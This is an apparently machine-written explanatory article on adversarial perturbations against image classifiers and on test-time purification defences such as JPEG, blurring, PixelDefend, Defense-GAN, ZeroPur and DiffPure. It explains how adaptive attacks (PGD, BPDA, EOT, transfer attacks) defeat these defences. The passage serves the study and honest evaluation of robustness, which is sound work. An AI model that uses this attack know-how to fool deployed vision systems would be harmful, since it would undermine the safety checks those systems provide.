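# Removing adversarial perturbations from images at inference time: how the defences work and how to test them

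## Adversarial perturbations, robust accuracy and the attacker who knows the defence

An image classifier maps pixel values to labels. In CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with ten classes, each image is 32 by 32 pixels. The classifier receives a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, 3,072 numbers in all, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixel values, chosen to make the classifier err. The altered image looks the same to a person, but the prediction may change from "ship" to "frog", often with high confidence. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) traces research on the problem to papers by Biggio and colleagues in 2013 and Szegedy and colleagues in 2014.

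Some defences change how the classifier is trained. Others, called purification, leave the classifier unchanged and try to remove the perturbation before it classifies the image. The component that does this is called a purifier. How well a purifier works depends on what an attacker can do to counter it, so we start with the attacker.

### Why many tiny changes add up

A very simple classifier could multiply each of the 3,072 inputs by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, add up the results and label the image "ship" if the total is positive. An attacker who knows the weights can raise each input that has a positive weight by 8/255 (about 0.031, or eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 colour scale) and lower each input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change raises the total by only about 0.0003, but all 3,072 together raise it by about 0.96.

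If every change keeps its size but its sign is chosen at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.017. The two perturbations are equally large at every pixel, but the attacker's moves the total 55 times as far (55 is roughly the square root of 3,072). This is why a classifier's tolerance of random noise is a poor guide to its tolerance of an attacker. A purifier that removed nine tenths of the attacker's perturbation would leave a shift of 0.096, still more than five times the effect of random noise at full strength.

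*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases its explanation on this arithmetic. The largest change to any one input stays fixed as the number of inputs grows, but the combined effect can grow in proportion to that number. An image from ImageNet, the larger benchmark with 1,000 classes, commonly enters a classifier as 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. With weights of the same size, changes of only 4/255 would shift the total by about 24.

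The linear example shows that having many inputs is enough to make a classifier vulnerable, but that may not be the whole reason deep networks are vulnerable, because they are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports an exact calculation of how network outputs vary along a line through an image. The outputs were markedly non-linear even within small perturbations, and more so in adversarial directions than in random ones. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) lists several rival explanations. According to one, any classifier that makes errors on noisy images should be expected to have adversarial examples. According to another, the perturbations contain "non-robust features", patterns that help to tell the classes apart although people do not notice them. This is supported by the finding that a classifier can learn its task from adversarial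 examples alone. If this explanation is right, a purifier that treats the perturbation as meaningless noise is based on a false assumption.

### Budgets and projected gradient descent

With no limit on the change, an attacker could replace the ship with a frog. Every test therefore fixes a perturbation budget, written ε, and a norm, which is a way of measuring the perturbation's size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, which is ordinary length. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the field's main public leaderboard, adopted what had become the usual settings: ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. These limits are meant to be small enough that the true label stays the same. The ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 allows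 much larger perturbations than the ℓ2 budget. A perturbation that uses the whole ℓ∞ budget at every value has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 allowance. In the linear example, the best perturbation moves the total by 0.96 under the ℓ∞ budget and by 0.28 under the ℓ2 budget. A robust accuracy therefore can't be interpreted without its norm and budget.

A defended classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

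For the linear classifier the best attack follows directly from the weights. For a network the attacker needs the gradient, which gives, for each input value, how fast the classifier's loss (its numerical measure of error) rises as that value changes. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, follows the gradient in small steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, write the update as

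$$x_{i+1} = \Pi\big(x_i + \alpha_i \,\operatorname{sign} \nabla_x L(f(x_i), y)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the image after $i$ steps, $f$ the classifier, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the loss and $\alpha_i$ the step size. The update uses only the sign of each gradient entry because an ℓ∞ budget allows every value the same change, however much it affects the loss. The projection Π clips each value to within ε of the original image and to the range from 0 to 1. A single step of size ε finds the best perturbation for the linear classifier. In a network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the attacker recomputes it at each step, 200 times in Lee and Kim's experiments.

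### What the attacker knows

Lee and Kim sort attackers by their knowledge. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the internals of the classifier or the defence, a grey-box attacker knows part of them, and a white-box attacker can obtain everything, including the weights. For randomised defences, Croce, Gowal and colleagues specify that the white-box attacker has the model, its weights and the code of the defence, but not the state of the random number generator. Such an attacker knows how much noise the defence will add, but not the exact noise. An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence using this knowledge.

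Attackers can often succeed without the target model's weights, which defenders may argue they rarely have. Perturbations transfer between models, so an attacker can compute one on a substitute and use it against the target. Croce, Gowal and colleagues did this to a defence by Kang and colleagues that adds a layer governed by a differential equation to a robust classifier. The defence's published accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57.76%. Perturbations computed on the underlying classifier alone, with no gradient from the added layer, reduced it to 52.2%, slightly below the classifier's 53.9% without the added layer.

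An attacker can also do without the substitute. The RayS attack uses no gradients, only the label that the target returns for each query. It reduced the robust accuracy of a purification defence by Alfarra and colleagues from a reported 79.2% to 66.6%, the same as that of the underlying classifier. The defence's whole apparent gain of more than twelve points had come from testing it with attacks that relied on misleading gradients.

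Secrecy may well make a defence harder to attack. But that protection depends on the attacker not knowing how the defence works, which the defender can do little to control and no accuracy figure can guarantee. White-box results are measured against an attacker who already knows the defence, so they still apply if its details leak.

### Why measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound

Suppose an attack runs on 1,000 test images and changes the prediction on 400 of them. Each success is a proof, because anyone can check that the perturbation is within the budget and that the classifier gets the result wrong. Some of the other 600 images may still have a perturbation that works but that the attack never tried. The true robust accuracy is the share of images for which no perturbation within the budget works, so the experiment shows only that it is at most 60%.

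Robust accuracy can't be calculated by testing every possible perturbation. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image could only go fully up or fully down, there would be 2^3072 candidates, a number with 925 digits. The *RobustBench* paper notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which in practice rules out an efficient general method. A figure such as "robust accuracy of 70%" in the literature on defences is therefore an upper bound, and how close it is to the true value depends on how good the attack was. The exceptions are figures from mathematical certificates, which prove a lower bound, usually a much looser one.

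Reported robust accuracy therefore tends to fall as attacks improve, even for unchanged models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four ImageNet classifiers under two attacks on the same 1,000 images, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. A ResNet-101 scored 46.5% under 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack. The most robust of the four dropped less, from 63.9% to 62.3%.

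AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and differ in the loss they maximise. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Adding an attack can only lower the result, so the lowest figure from any valid attack is the best estimate of robust accuracy.

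Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, so subtracting the undefended classifier's figure from the defended one's does not reliably show whether a defence helps. The difference between two upper bounds does not bound the true difference. If the defence hinders the attack, measured robust accuracy rises even when true robust accuracy is unchanged. Three CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench are clear examples. Each adds a component to a published robust classifier, and each showed a gain under AutoAttack that a further attack reversed.

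| Added component and base classifier | Base alone | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse is an operator that alters a trained network's internal signals. The attack that erased its gain used BPDA, which replaces a component that is hard to differentiate with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. The neural ODE block is again Kang and colleagues' design, this time on a stronger base model, and perturbations transferred from that base model defeated it. The small losses in the last column are no more proven than the gains were, because the base models' figures are also upper bounds, but the evidence that these defences help is gone.

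### Adversarial training and the state of the leaderboard

The standard of comparison for any purifier is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier on perturbed images. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \Big]$$

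The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation δ that increases the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights θ to reduce that loss. If the inner maximum were computed exactly and were small for an image, no allowed perturbation could fool the classifier on that image. In practice a few steps of PGD only approximate the maximum, so there is no such guarantee, and the measured robust accuracy is again only an upper bound. Madry and colleagues nonetheless argued from experiments that PGD is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients, and their approach has held up well. RobustBench still lists their CIFAR-10 classifier, with 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy. An ordinary classifier on the same list has 94.78% clean and 0% robust accuracy.

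In April 2026, a WideResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million additional synthetic images ranked first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the same model first in June. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found no entry newer than 2024 when he checked the leaderboard in July. He names a MeanSparse model as the most robust instead, at 75.28%, because he counts only AutoAttack results.

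ImageNet results are harder to compare. In the table from the project's code repository, which Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page reproduces, a Swin-L network from the MIMIR method leads with 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy. Two papers outside the table report higher robust accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack for a model with a billion parameters and a billion training images, and *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54%. These figures are directly comparable with the leaderboard's only if the perturbation budget and the test images are the same. The Swin-L that scores 62.3% in Reznik and colleagues' list scores 59.56% in the leaderboard table, probably because the two evaluations drew different samples. A claimed gain of two points on 1,000 images is within that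 sort of variation.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. Among the robust models that Bunzel could match with an ordinary model of the same architecture, clean accuracy was on average 7.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. Much of purification's appeal is that it might protect an existing classifier without retraining it or losing that accuracy.

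RobustBench excludes most purifiers. It accepts only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the input, contain no randomness, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Each rule excludes a way to defeat standard attacks without gaining robustness. Zero gradients give PGD no direction to follow. Randomness makes the gradient noisy, and it also makes robust accuracy ambiguous, because the same image may get different labels on different runs. An optimisation loop makes the gradient very demanding or impractical to compute. Purifiers often break these rules because rounding colour values flattens the gradient, adding noise is random, and optimising the image requires a loop. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues accept that randomness can bring real robustness, and they promise to lift the restrictions once a reliable standard test exists. For now, such defences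 need adaptive attacks, which "cannot be standardized by definition", according to RobustBench's FAQ.

Many defences that fall outside the leaderboard's rules still publish an AutoAttack figure. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a randomised classifier, nearly three points above the leaderboard's first place. It used AutoAttack's variant for randomised models, with gradients averaged over 20 random runs, a technique known as EOT. This is a more serious test than plain AutoAttack, but there is no agreed standard for how many runs, or which attacks, are enough. Lee and Kim show how much the result can depend on the choice of attack. DiffPure, a purifier that adds noise to an image and removes it with a generative model, kept 63.60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but 46.84% under PGD with averaged gradients at the same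 budget.

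## Filtering the image before classification

The earliest purifiers were ordinary image-processing operations. An adversarial perturbation is faint and finely detailed, and the object in the picture usually isn't, so discarding faint detail might remove the perturbation and leave the object. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five such operations on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, a standard network that classifies about 76% of clean images correctly.

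### Compression, rounding and smoothing

JPEG compression represents each small block of an image as a sum of wave-like patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, with the coarsest rounding for the finest patterns. This rounding can remove both a faint perturbation and faint detail in the original image. Guo and colleagues compressed images at quality 75 out of 100.

Bit-depth reduction rounds the colour values directly. With 3 bits per value, as in Guo and colleagues' tests, eight levels remain, spaced 1/7 (about 0.143) apart. If an attacker raises a pixel value of 0.15 by 0.031, the usual CIFAR-10 budget, both 0.15 and 0.181 round to 0.143, so the change vanishes. But the same increase moves a value of 0.20 to 0.231, past the 0.214 midpoint between two levels. The original value rounds to 0.143 and the altered one to 0.286, so the defence enlarges the change from 0.031 to 0.143.

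On average, these two cases cancel out. If pixel values are spread evenly, a rise of 0.031 pushes about 22% of them past a midpoint. After rounding, those values change by 0.143 and the rest don't change, so the average change is 0.22 × 0.143, or about 0.031, the same as without rounding. The linear classifier of the previous section adds up its weighted inputs, so its total would still shift by about 0.96.

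Blurring replaces each value with an average over its neighbours, so increases and decreases in adjacent pixels cancel. Suppose the signs of the linear classifier's weights vary at random from pixel to pixel, and the blur averages over 3-by-3 squares. The attacker's original perturbation would then shift the total by only 0.11 instead of 0.96. However, an attacker who knows about the blur can work out how each pixel affects the total after blurring, choose the signs of the perturbation accordingly, and shift the total by about 0.26. The blur does help this classifier, but a test with the original perturbation would overstate how much.

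Blurring lowers accuracy on clean images because it removes fine detail that the classifier uses. *ZeroPur* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) included a plain Gaussian blur as a baseline, and it lowered the clean accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 93.10% to 76.35%. ImageNet images have more pixels and can lose more detail, and a ResNet-50 behind the same kind of filter still had a clean accuracy of 71.29%.

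Total-variation smoothing tries to flatten faint texture without softening the main edges. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Guo and colleagues' version discards half the pixels at random and then looks for the image $z$ that minimises

$$\|M \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda \,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

where $x$ is the incoming image and $M$ is 1 at the pixels kept and 0 elsewhere. The first term holds $z$ close to the surviving pixels, and the second penalises variation. The defence has to solve this problem afresh for every image, which slows classification, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out. A more drastic filter, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from a store of a million small patches cut from clean training images, so that none of the attacker's own pixels remain.

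Quilting greatly reduced the clean accuracy of a network that had not been trained on quilted images. Guo and colleagues recovered much of the loss by retraining on transformed images, reaching 69.66% clean accuracy with quilting and 66.29% with total-variation smoothing. Those figures are still six to ten points below the original, and retraining loses the convenience of leaving the classifier unchanged.

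Random resizing and padding is meant to disrupt the alignment between the perturbation and the network's internal grid, rather than erase the perturbation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes a version by Xie and colleagues that enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a black frame 331 pixels wide, with 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The image grows by at most about a tenth, so accuracy on clean images should fall only slightly.

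These operations did well against attackers who knew the network but not the filter. Guo and colleagues report that, without retraining the network, averaging predictions over 30 random crops gave the right label for 40 to 60% of attacked images, and total-variation smoothing or quilting did so for 30 to 40%. The best combination of retrained networks and filters correctly classified about 71% of attacked images when the perturbations were computed on a different network. Guo and colleagues credited their strongest filters' success to the fact that they behave randomly and an attacker cannot easily differentiate through them.

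### Projecting onto a learned model of images

A filter does not model what images normally look like. PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, does this with a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel from those before it and so assigns a probability to a whole image. Song and colleagues argued that adversarial images mostly have low probability under this model. PixelDefend approximates the most probable image near the input by working through the image and choosing likely values, without changing any value by more than a fixed limit. It also shifts clean images towards more typical ones, which may remove unusual but real detail.

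Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, passes less of the input to the classifier. A generator $G$, trained to produce realistic images, turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture. The defence uses gradient descent from several random starting points to find the $z$ whose picture $G(z)$ is closest to the input, and the classifier receives only $G(z)$. Clean images also lose anything the generator cannot produce. That may be why the designers argued that the defence was secure on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, but made no such argument for the more varied CIFAR-10.

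Both methods assume that the classifier will correctly label any image that fits the model of natural images. Diffusion purification, covered in the next section, makes much the same assumption but uses a stronger generative model.

### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been reported as robust to a white-box attacker, based on experiments rather than proofs. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues named obfuscated gradients. The design of such a defence deprives an attack of useful gradients, so the attack fails even though adversarial perturbations exist.

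A defence can obfuscate gradients in three ways. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, typically because the defence contains a step such as rounding that has no useful derivative. Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. If it resizes images randomly, for example, a perturbation computed from the gradient for one resizing may fail on the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence runs many rounds of computation, each feeding the next, because the chain rule multiplies a long series of factors whose product can become extremely small or large.

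Athalye and colleagues countered shattered gradients with BPDA, short for backward pass differentiable approximation. Write $g$ for the filter and $f$ for the classifier's loss. When $g$ rounds to eight levels, its graph is a staircase with slope zero everywhere except at the jumps. By the chain rule the gradient of $f(g(x))$ is therefore zero too, and PGD never moves. Since rounding leaves each value roughly where it was, $g(x) \approx x$, BPDA treats the slope of $g$ as 1:

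$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

For the pixel at 0.20, with steps of 0.01, the attack first runs the real defence forwards, so the classifier receives 0.143 and produces a loss. On the backward pass, the attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's input, which is positive here, and applies it to the original pixel as though the rounding were not there. The pixel moves to 0.21, which still rounds to 0.143. The next step takes it to 0.22, past the midpoint, so the classifier receives 0.286, and the attack computes its gradients at that value from then on. The same procedure raises the pixel at 0.15 only to 0.181, where it reaches the budget and still rounds to 0.143. The attack does not need to change the rounded value of every pixel, because enough others are close to a midpoint.

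The attacker uses the approximation only in the backward pass. If the attacker also dropped the rounding in the forward pass, they would mistake the useless change at 0.15 for progress and miss the jump at 0.20. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the defence with the approximation in both passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend.

For stochastic gradients, they used EOT, which favours a perturbation that works on most random draws. For vanishing and exploding gradients, they proposed a change of variable. Against Defense-GAN, for instance, an attacker can search the generator's pictures directly for one that looks like the original and fools the classifier, instead of differentiating through the defence's search for a matching picture.

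Athalye and colleagues used these tools to defeat six of the seven defences completely and one partially, within the budgets the designers had chosen. The table gives the results for the filters and projections.

| Defence | Test set and budget | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' strongest filters | ImageNet, perturbation 1% of the image's ℓ2 length | over 60% | 0% |
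| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, 0.005 in per-pixel ℓ2 | 70% to over 95%, depending on the model | 55% |

BPDA with the identity was enough to defeat JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction. Attacking total-variation smoothing and quilting also required EOT, because both are random and hard to differentiate. Xie and colleagues had dismissed an attack over a large number of resizing patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried one out, and accuracy stayed at zero even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier erred on all ten random draws.

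Defense-GAN kept the most accuracy because its search for a matching image is imprecise, which is not the reason its designers gave. For every image they attacked, Athalye and colleagues found a digit that the generator could produce and the classifier would misclassify, at only 1.46 times the distance needed to fool the undefended classifier. A perfect projection would leave these digits unchanged, and the defence would fail. The real search tends to alter them slightly, which kept accuracy at 55%. This is a problem for the idea behind projection, since a better optimiser would weaken the defence.

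The filters also added little to classifiers that were already robust. An adversarially trained classifier was no more robust with PixelDefend in front of it than without it. Thermometer encoding, a relative of rounding that replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, made adversarial training less effective. The combination had a claimed accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10, but this fell to 30% under BPDA, well below the accuracy of adversarial training without the encoding. The training had used a weaker attack that worked around the encoding, and the classifier had learned to resist only that attack.

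Guo and colleagues tested against an attacker who did not know the filter, and some of the protection may be real against such an attacker. Athalye and colleagues concede that quilting may be stronger when the attacker lacks full details of the process. But non-differentiability and randomness, the two properties that Guo and colleagues recommended, turned out to hinder one way of searching for perturbations without stopping the perturbations themselves from working.

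### ZeroPur: blur as a guide

More elaborate defences have since reused simple image operations. ZeroPur, Liu and colleagues' own method, uses blur to find a direction for correcting the image. It adds a little noise to the input and compares the classifier's internal features for the noisy image and a blurred copy. It then changes the image slightly to make the two sets of features more alike, and repeats this ten times. The result gives a rough direction in which the features should move. A second stage returns to the original input and takes 50 steps to push its features in that direction, with a penalty on large changes to keep clean images mostly as they were.

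ZeroPur needs no training, and its reported accuracy is very high. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with strong data augmentation, but never on adversarial images, had 85.02% clean and 82.76% robust accuracy. The robust accuracy is nine points above that of the most robust model on the leaderboard. With an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 4/255, clean accuracy was 71.88% and robust accuracy was 67.09%.

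Liu and colleagues obtained these numbers with AutoAttack's version for randomised defences, which they ran with two forms of PGD and without the gradient-free Square Attack. Their results suggest that the attack targeted the classifier alone, not the classifier with ZeroPur in front. Under the same attack, the plain Gaussian blur kept 60.35% robust accuracy on ImageNet, slightly more than the best adversarially trained network in the leaderboard's table. But a blur is a weighted average, so gradients pass through it easily. A classifier with a blur in front is an ordinary network with one extra layer, and an attack on the whole network should leave very little of that accuracy.

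A second sign is that ZeroPur's robust accuracy was higher than its clean accuracy in two cases. With only its first stage switched on, it had 49.56% clean and 58.82% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In an ℓ2 test on the strongly augmented WideResNet, the full method had 81.52% clean and 86.61% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy under a competent attack, because leaving the image unchanged is always within the budget.

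Liu and colleagues also ran attacks that took the defence into account. One was BPDA, run for up to 40 steps, with the real purifier in the forward pass and the identity function in the backward pass. Croce and colleagues warn that this substitution can be too weak when a purifier takes many steps, and ZeroPur takes 60. ZeroPur's updates also use only the sign of a gradient, which has no useful derivative, and it starts from random noise, so all three causes of obfuscated gradients are present. Another attack had an adjustable weight. Raising the weight narrowed ZeroPur's advantage over the undefended classifier but also made the attack less effective against that classifier.

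Liu and colleagues know the 2018 results and argue that ZeroPur differs from the old filters because it uses blur only to guide the correction. That describes the method fairly, but an attacker who can predict the correction can still plan for it. The 82.76% is best read as accuracy against an attacker who does not know that ZeroPur is in use.

### Averaging the features of shifted images

Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, revive the idea behind random resizing but average inside the network. Their defence shifts the image by every whole number of pixels up to $d$ in each direction, which makes 49 copies for $d = 3$. It computes the network's features $\phi$ for each copy, shifts each feature map back into place and takes the mean:

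$$\hat{\phi}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{g_i}\big(\phi(g_i(x))\big)$$

Here $g_i$ is a shift and $A_{g_i}$ realigns the features. The image's own features should be similar across the shifted copies, so averaging should preserve them, while the perturbation's effects should differ between copies and partly cancel. Accuracy on clean ImageNet images rose slightly, from 74.90% to 75.16%.

If the perturbation's effects were uncorrelated across the 49 copies, averaging would reduce their typical size to a seventh. Lao and colleagues measured the correlation when the attacker differentiates through all the shifts, and found averages between 0.09 and 0.41, depending on the layer. At the last layer's correlation of 0.36, averaging would shrink the effects only to about 60% of their original size. Averaging therefore weakens an informed attack somewhat, but far less than it would if the effects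 were uncorrelated.

The defence reportedly recovers up to 68.1% of the accuracy lost to an attack. That figure is for top-5 accuracy on ImageNet under PGD at 2/255, half the usual budget. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the true label is among the network's five best guesses. The attack reduced it from 92.91% to about 61%, and the defence raised it to 82.64%. At 4/255, the defence raised ordinary top-1 accuracy from about 4% to 42.52%.

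Lao and colleagues report accuracy under an attack that takes gradients through the defence only for CIFAR-10, on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Without the defence, that network scored 46.37% under 100 steps of PGD. With the shifts added, it scored 55.17% if the attacker ignored them and 52.39% if the attacker used the gradients of every shifted copy. The second attack removed about a third of the gain, leaving six points. This is better evidence than there is for ZeroPur, but it comes from a network that was already robust. They give no such figure for an ordinary network, an MLP-Mixer whose accuracy rose from 0.03% to 65.38% at 8/255.

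Lao and colleagues also report no AutoAttack results for attacks through the defence. When the attacker ignores the shifts, the defence raises accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.11% to 49.78%. The defence is differentiable, and it is deterministic when it uses every shift, so running AutoAttack on all of it would not require BPDA or EOT. Lao and colleagues count it as an advantage that an attack through all 49 copies needs 10.6 gigabytes of memory for one ImageNet-sized image. An attacker can avoid using most of that memory by processing the copies one at a time and adding up their gradients. Athalye and colleagues had already rejected this kind of argument in 2018, because a defence that takes ten times as long to break is no more robust if the same perturbation eventually breaks it.

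## Adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network that has learned to remove Gaussian noise from images. It can generate new images by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used one to clean existing images instead. Its method, DiffPure, adds enough noise to the incoming image to drown out any perturbation, then uses the model to remove the noise. Blurring also removes fine detail, but a diffusion model can fill in plausible detail afterwards. According to *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023), Blau and colleagues developed a very similar idea at the same time.

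### DiffPure step by step

A diffusion model comes with a noise schedule, usually of 1,000 steps. Step $t$ multiplies every colour value by $\sqrt{1-\beta_t}$ and adds Gaussian noise of variance $\beta_t$, which in the common schedule rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. Colour values run from −1 to 1 here, so every distance is twice as large as on the 0-to-1 scale. Since many small Gaussian noises add up to one larger one, the defence can jump straight to a chosen stopping time $t^*$:

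$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\; x_a + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;\epsilon$$

Here $x_a$ is the attacked image, $\epsilon$ is noise with standard deviation 1 at every value, and $\bar\alpha_{t^*}$ is the product of $1-\beta_t$ over the first $t^*$ steps. After 100 steps, $\bar\alpha$ is 0.897, so the image keeps 95% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32.

The network takes a noisy image and the step number and returns an estimate of the noise, $\hat\epsilon$. The purifier uses this estimate to go back one step at a time:

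$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - c_t\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}} + \sigma_t z$$

The factor $c_t = \beta_t / \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ sets how much of the estimated noise the purifier subtracts. The last term adds fresh noise $z$, scaled by $\sigma_t$. In the first of 100 reverse steps, the purifier subtracts about 2% of the estimated noise and adds new noise with a standard deviation of 0.045. The subtraction slightly outweighs the addition, so the noise level falls at each step and reaches zero at the end. This procedure is called DDPM sampling. A variant, DDIM, leaves out the fresh noise and can cover the same range in a few large steps. The unchanged classifier then labels the result.

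The diffusion model needs no access to the classifier and no attacked images for training, so it can purify images for any classifier that works on the same kind of image.

### How much noise to add

Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much removes the object, and the model then fills the gap with something plausible that may belong to another class. Nie and colleagues stopped adding noise after 10% of the schedule for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, 7.5% under the ℓ2 budget and 15% for ImageNet. As they increased the stopping time $t^*$, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. Larger perturbations need a larger $t^*$, so anyone who fixes $t^*$ is making an assumption about the size of the perturbation, although Nie and colleagues presented the defence as independent of the attack.

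Lee and Kim varied the number of noising steps from 30 to 300 on CIFAR-10 and attacked each version with PGD using averaged gradients. Clean accuracy fell as the number of steps increased, while robust accuracy rose up to 200 steps, twice DiffPure's default, and then declined. Between 100 and 200 steps, robust accuracy rose from 44.77% to 50.43% with DDPM sampling and from 37.15% to 51.29% with DDIM.

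The decline after 200 noising steps may not be general. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, found that robust accuracy kept rising as they added steps. Lee and Kim always removed the noise in five steps, so at 300 noising steps each reverse step had to cover 60. This coarse denoising could explain part of the decline they found. When Li and colleagues cut the DDPM reverse steps from 100 to five at $t^*=100$, clean accuracy fell from 90.49% to 68.75%.

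### What the noise hides and what it leaves

Nie and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after $t$ steps of noising and $q_t$ the distribution of attacked images after the same steps. Then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t} D_{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) \le 0$$

The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how easy it is to tell two distributions apart, so more noise always makes clean and attacked images harder to distinguish. It also does this to any other two collections of images, such as ships and frogs. For the defence to work on an attacked image of a ship, the noise must hide the perturbation before it hides the ship, but the theorem doesn't give the rate at which either disappears.

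A perturbation of 8/255 is 0.063 on the −1 to 1 scale. After 100 steps of the noise schedule, it has shrunk to 0.059, less than a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. An observer who knew the clean value and the attacker's change, and had to decide from one noisy value whether the change was there, would be right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The noise hides the change at each pixel, but an observer who knows both images can easily tell them apart by using all 3,072 values together. The perturbation's total length is 0.059 × √3,072, or about 3.3, while the noise along any single direction has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so the perturbation is about ten noise standard deviations long. If the observer had to say which image lay under the noise, they would be wrong about once in seven million tries. The linear classifier from the first section behaves in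 the same way. This much noise typically moves its total by 0.09, but the attacker's perturbation moves it by 0.96.

| Noising steps | Image contrast kept | Noise per value | Length of the perturbation, in noise standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99% | 0.11 | 32 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.32 | 10 |
| 200 | 81% | 0.58 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 63% | 0.78 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 28% | 0.96 | 1.0 |

Hiding the whole pattern would take about 500 steps and leave little of the picture. The margin is even wider on ImageNet, where the perturbation is about 27 noise standard deviations long with 256 by 256 pixels, a budget of 4/255 and 150 steps.

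These figures compare one clean image with its attacked copy. They don't contradict the theorem, because whole distributions can overlap more than any such pair. But they do show that adding noise is not enough to remove the perturbation. The denoiser also has to discard the pattern, and it will do so only if it treats the pattern more like noise than like part of a picture. An attacker who can query the denoiser can search for patterns that it keeps.

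A second theorem limits how far the purified image $\hat{x}$ can end up from the clean image $x$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat{x}-x\| \le \|\epsilon_a\| + R + P$$

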